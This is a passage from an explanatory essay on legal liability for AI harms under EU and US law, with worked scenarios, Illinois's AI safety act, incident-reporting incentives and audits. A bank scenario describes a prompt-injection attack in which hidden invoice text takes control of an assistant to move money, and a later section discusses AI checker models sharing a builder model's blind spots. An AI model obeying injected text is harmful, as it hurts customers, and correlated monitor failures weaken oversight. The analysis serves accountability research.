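- a digital service that the product depends on
- a substantial modification
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe

Suppose an AI heating controller is safe when it goes on sale in 2027. A year later somebody discovers an attack that turns the heating off in winter, and a customer's pipes freeze and burst. Under the Directive, if the manufacturer could have sent an update and didn't, it is liable for the damage. If it sent one and the owner ignored it, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing. The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but the Cyber Resilience Act has rules on that.

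Control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is whether the defect could have been discovered using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under the manufacturer's control, regardless of what the company actually knew. A published flaw report could therefore end this defence even if the developer never read it.

Claimants also get some help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court will also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that the law requires. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without having to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

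Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used purely for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. Financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination don't count on their own, so the Munich customer whose address leaked from the shop would have to claim under the GDPR instead.

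### Lawsuits and public enforcement in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law. People harmed by an AI system mostly rely on state law, which generally offers them two kinds of claim.

A negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A flaw report that sat unread for three months would be strong evidence of carelessness. Product liability in principle depends on the product, not the company's conduct, but many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which leads to similar arguments. Courts also have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Under either kind of claim, courts often refuse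 compensation for purely financial loss, so businesses depend heavily on their contracts.

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even if no victim sues. Both can use laws against unfair or deceptive practices, which might apply to a developer that advertises prompt security fixes and then ignores a known flaw. The FTC can demand changes to a product, as when it ordered Everalbum to delete its model, but it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. It also has no such authority over banks, which have their own supervisors.

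Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the state's attorney general more specific powers. A large developer that fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The money goes to a state fund. Victims can't sue under the Act, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

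### A bank that stays on the old version

Suppose a German bank offers an assistant in its app under its own name. A software firm, the integrator, built the assistant on a model hosted by its developer, an AI company, and all of it reached the market in January 2027. In February a researcher reports that text hidden in an invoice can take control of the assistant. On 1 March the developer releases a patched version and warns the other two companies, but it keeps the old version available for six months. The bank stays on the old version because it hasn't finished testing the new one. In May an attacker uses the flaw to send €2,000 from a customer's account and delete personal documents she had stored in the app, which cost €300 to replace.

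She should get the €2,000 back from the bank, because EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments that a customer did not authorise. The Directive doesn't cover that sum, which is a financial loss, but it does cover the €300 because the documents were private data. She can probably claim the full €300 from the bank, the integrator or the developer, and whoever pays can then seek a share from the others.

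The developer's patch may not protect it from liability. The preamble protects a manufacturer when a product's owner fails to install an update, but only for defects that appear after the product goes on sale, and this flaw was in the model from the start. The developer also still hosts the old version and could withdraw it, so the update is arguably within its control. The bank's delay doesn't reduce what the developer owes the customer, because a third party's failure doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. No court has applied these rules yet, and one might well be more lenient towards a developer that patched quickly.

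The patch matters more when the companies divide the cost among themselves. The bank knew of the flaw for more than two months and needed only minutes to remove the assistant's permission to make payments, so it should bear most of the final cost.

Now suppose the bank received no notice. Most of the blame shifts to the integrator if it kept the developer's warning to itself, or to the developer if it warned nobody. The customer's claims stay the same either way, so she doesn't need to know which company failed to give notice.

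Suppose instead that the bank tries the patch and the assistant starts rejecting a third of valid payments. The bank has a good reason to return to the old version, and the developer has not yet supplied a usable repair. The developer now bears more of the responsibility, but the bank should still have limited payments or switched off the assistant while it waited for a working patch. If the patch had deleted customers' documents, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the original version was sound.

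In a third variation, the bank's monitor flags the transfer and an employee dismisses the alert. The bank's share of the liability rises because it missed a last chance to prevent the loss. The employee would rarely have to pay, since employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes that staff make at work.

Federal rules on electronic transfers would also entitle an American customer to get most or all of the stolen money back from her bank if she reported the theft promptly. Compensation for the documents would be harder to get, because she would have to prove carelessness or a defect under state law. Her best evidence would be that the bank kept using a version with a known flaw for two months. The patch would be a much better defence for the developer than it is in the EU.

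### How contracts move the cost

Under the Directive, a contract cannot limit what a company owes an injured person, but it can decide which company ultimately pays. A manufacturer that uses a small firm's software can agree to waive all claims against that firm.

Suppose the developer told nobody about the flaw, the attacker robbed 1,000 customers and the bank refunded €2 million. The integrator's contract with the bank limits the integrator's liability to €500,000. The developer's contract with the integrator limits the developer's liability to one year's fees (€60,000).

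| Company | Final cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | €1,500,000 | 75% |
| Integrator | €440,000 | 22% |
| Developer | €60,000 | 3% |

The developer was the only company at fault, yet it pays the least and has little financial reason to warn customers next time. Some national laws set aside contractual limits on liability for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but proving such conduct takes time and money. A large bank can negotiate the limit, whereas a small shop usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The most useful change for the bank to demand would probably be an exception for harm from a flaw the developer knew about and kept from its customers, since this would cost a careful developer almost nothing.

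### What public incidents reveal about these duties

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for evidence that organisations had carried out such duties. They selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated analysis to search the news reports and database entries for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

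| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act, Article 72) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident (AI Act, Article 73) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents they judged relevant |
| Recall, suspension or removal (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
| A data-protection impact assessment (GDPR, Article 35) | Evidence in 0.4% of incidents |
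| Compliance with the GDPR overall | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |

These figures suggest that people who read about an incident will rarely learn whether anyone monitored the system or reported the harm. They don't measure how often anyone broke the law, because the study can't establish which legal duties applied. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply in practice to any of these incidents, NIST's framework is voluntary, and companies seldom publish impact assessments.

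Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding doesn't replace a legal assessment, and they leave checking it against experts' judgements to future research. The figure for recalls and suspensions needs particular caution because Perez found a stop in only 20% of incidents from the same database. The samples differ, and Mumtaz and colleagues count withdrawals that came after the harm, but a keyword search may also pick up articles in which somebody only demanded a shutdown.

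The organisation's own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of those as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. They conclude that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single reform, though they acknowledge that 24 cases are few and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. However, they also used the way an incident came to light as one sign of whether a company had monitored its system, so much of the gap follows from how they defined compliance. Monitoring is probably worth having anyway, but this comparison is poor evidence of how much it helps.

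### Should the developer pay for everything?

People who favour developer liability argue that only the developer can remove a flaw from the model, and that one repair protects every customer. People who favour shared liability reply that deployers decide what the model can access. If the developer paid for every leak, they argue, a shop using the model would have less reason to restrict its agent's database login.

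Each argument is right about some flaws. Suppose a flaw would cost each of thirty shops €10,000. If the developer can remove it for €60,000 and each shop would otherwise need a €5,000 filter, the developer should fix it, because thirty filters would cost €150,000. If each shop can prevent the harm for €500 by limiting what a login can access, the shops should do that, because it would cost only €15,000 in total. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, though a court may struggle to work out who that was. The EU lets the injured person claim from any liable company and leaves the companies to argue about their shares. That seems the fairest starting point, as long as contracts don't undo it.

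By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), as introduced, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon or by a crime that an AI commits autonomously. Even a careless developer would be protected if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

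The best argument for such a shield is that it rewards developers for publicly committing to safety measures. But publishing a protocol is much easier than preventing a disaster, and victims would be left to sue deployers that could never pay $1 billion. The Act Illinois adopted in July contains no shield.

### Does fear of lawsuits keep incidents secret?

A company that reports an incident may give plaintiffs their first evidence against it. Suppose an American developer expects $2 million in claims if it reports an incident, and none if nobody finds out. If it hides the incident and is caught, it pays the $2 million plus a $1 million penalty. Hiding the incident is then cheaper unless the chance of getting caught is above two in three. With a penalty of $8 million, the threshold falls to one in five. This calculation overstates the temptation, because companies also worry about their reputation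 and their employees have consciences. Nobody has good data on how many AI incidents companies hide for this reason.

Lawmakers can make reporting safer without releasing companies from paying for harm. Illinois exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Under the EU Directive, a recall can count as evidence in court but doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective, so a company that stops a system voluntarily isn't admitting fault. In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement would suit AI near misses, since much can be learned from them and nobody needs to be compensated.

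Lawmakers can also protect employees who speak up, which gives companies less to gain from concealing problems. Illinois bars developers from retaliating when employees who handle the risk of critical incidents report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation.

### When the operator takes the blame

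The person nearest to the controls is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they absorb responsibility for a system they had limited control over.

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is the best-known example. The test car's software detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road more than five seconds before impact but never correctly identified her. Uber also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed her inattention too, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers. She could probably have prevented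 the death, and so could the company, by designing a test that didn't depend on one person watching an uneventful road for hours.

It is fair to hold an operator responsible if the warning was clear, the stop worked, and the operator had the time and authority to use the stop. The shop's night shift might meet none of these conditions. Its monitor produces 209 alerts a day, of which nine are real, so an employee who dismisses every alert is right 96% of the time. If that employee misses a leak, the main fault lies with whoever chose the monitor and the staffing.

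### Independent audits

An auditor can find such weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Annual audits in Illinois start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million), whichever is later.

The audit under Illinois's AI safety Act covers only the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report incidents is in another section. But a developer must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, and must follow that framework, so an auditor could still ask why staff let a dangerous test continue.

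The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can forbid copying and note-taking and can require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who presumably hopes to be hired again the next year.

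A clean audit would also leave open the most important question, which is whether the developer's framework is strong enough. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has the documents the law requires and keeps the promises in them, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) identifies another threat to independence. A builder and a checker with no financial ties may use the same AI model, or models trained on much the same data, and so overlook the same flaws. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the builder's average rate of making such flaws times the checker's average rate of missing them, plus the covariance between the two rates, which measures how far the builder and checker fail on the same cases.

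Suppose one model writes patches and another checks them. One patch in ten is hard to write, and each model fails on 55% of the hard patches and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. If their failures were unrelated, 1% of patches would be faulty and still pass the check. Because both models fail more often on the hard patches, 3.25% are faulty and still pass.

Ghanem proposes to measure this by comparing how often the checker misses flaws from the builder and from an unrelated source. Studies have found correlated errors between pairs of models, but the idea that models that build, defend and test software all fail together is still a hypothesis. Auditors can reduce the problem by using a different kind of model or conventional analysis tools, and by having people examine the most important cases. Illinois requires the audit report to describe its methodology, which would be a sensible place to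 list the models the auditor used.

### Who holds regulators to account?

A company that receives a wrongful order can usually go to court, but getting the order lifted is easier than getting compensation. The US government is generally immune from claims over its officials' policy judgements, and EU law allows compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach. Customers are in a weaker position than the company, and a shop that lost Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 would have struggled even to begin a claim over an unpublished order.

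It is harder to challenge an authority for ordering a stop too late than for ordering one wrongly. A company ordered to stop has a decision to appeal and the money to appeal it. When an authority reads a warning and does nothing, it may leave no written decision, and people injured later may never learn of the warning. If officials are criticized only for the orders they give, they have a reason to wait.

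An order can also change who pays for harm. Under the Directive, a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that results from complying with a legal requirement. Suppose an authority orders a developer to add a filter to a medical assistant, and the filter removes a warning that a patient needed. If a court treats the order as a legal requirement, the developer may owe the patient nothing, and she would have to try to claim against the authority. Where there is time, officials should therefore order a result, such as an end to a particular kind of answer, and let the developer choose the method.

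Regulators could keep the same kind of record they expect of companies: when they learned of a danger, how likely they thought it was, who decided what to do and why. An independent reviewer would later examine the decisions not to act as well as the orders. Illinois takes a small step in this direction. From 2029, its emergency agency must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information on critical incidents. The Act doesn't require the report to include how quickly the agency responded to each incident, but this would be easy to add.
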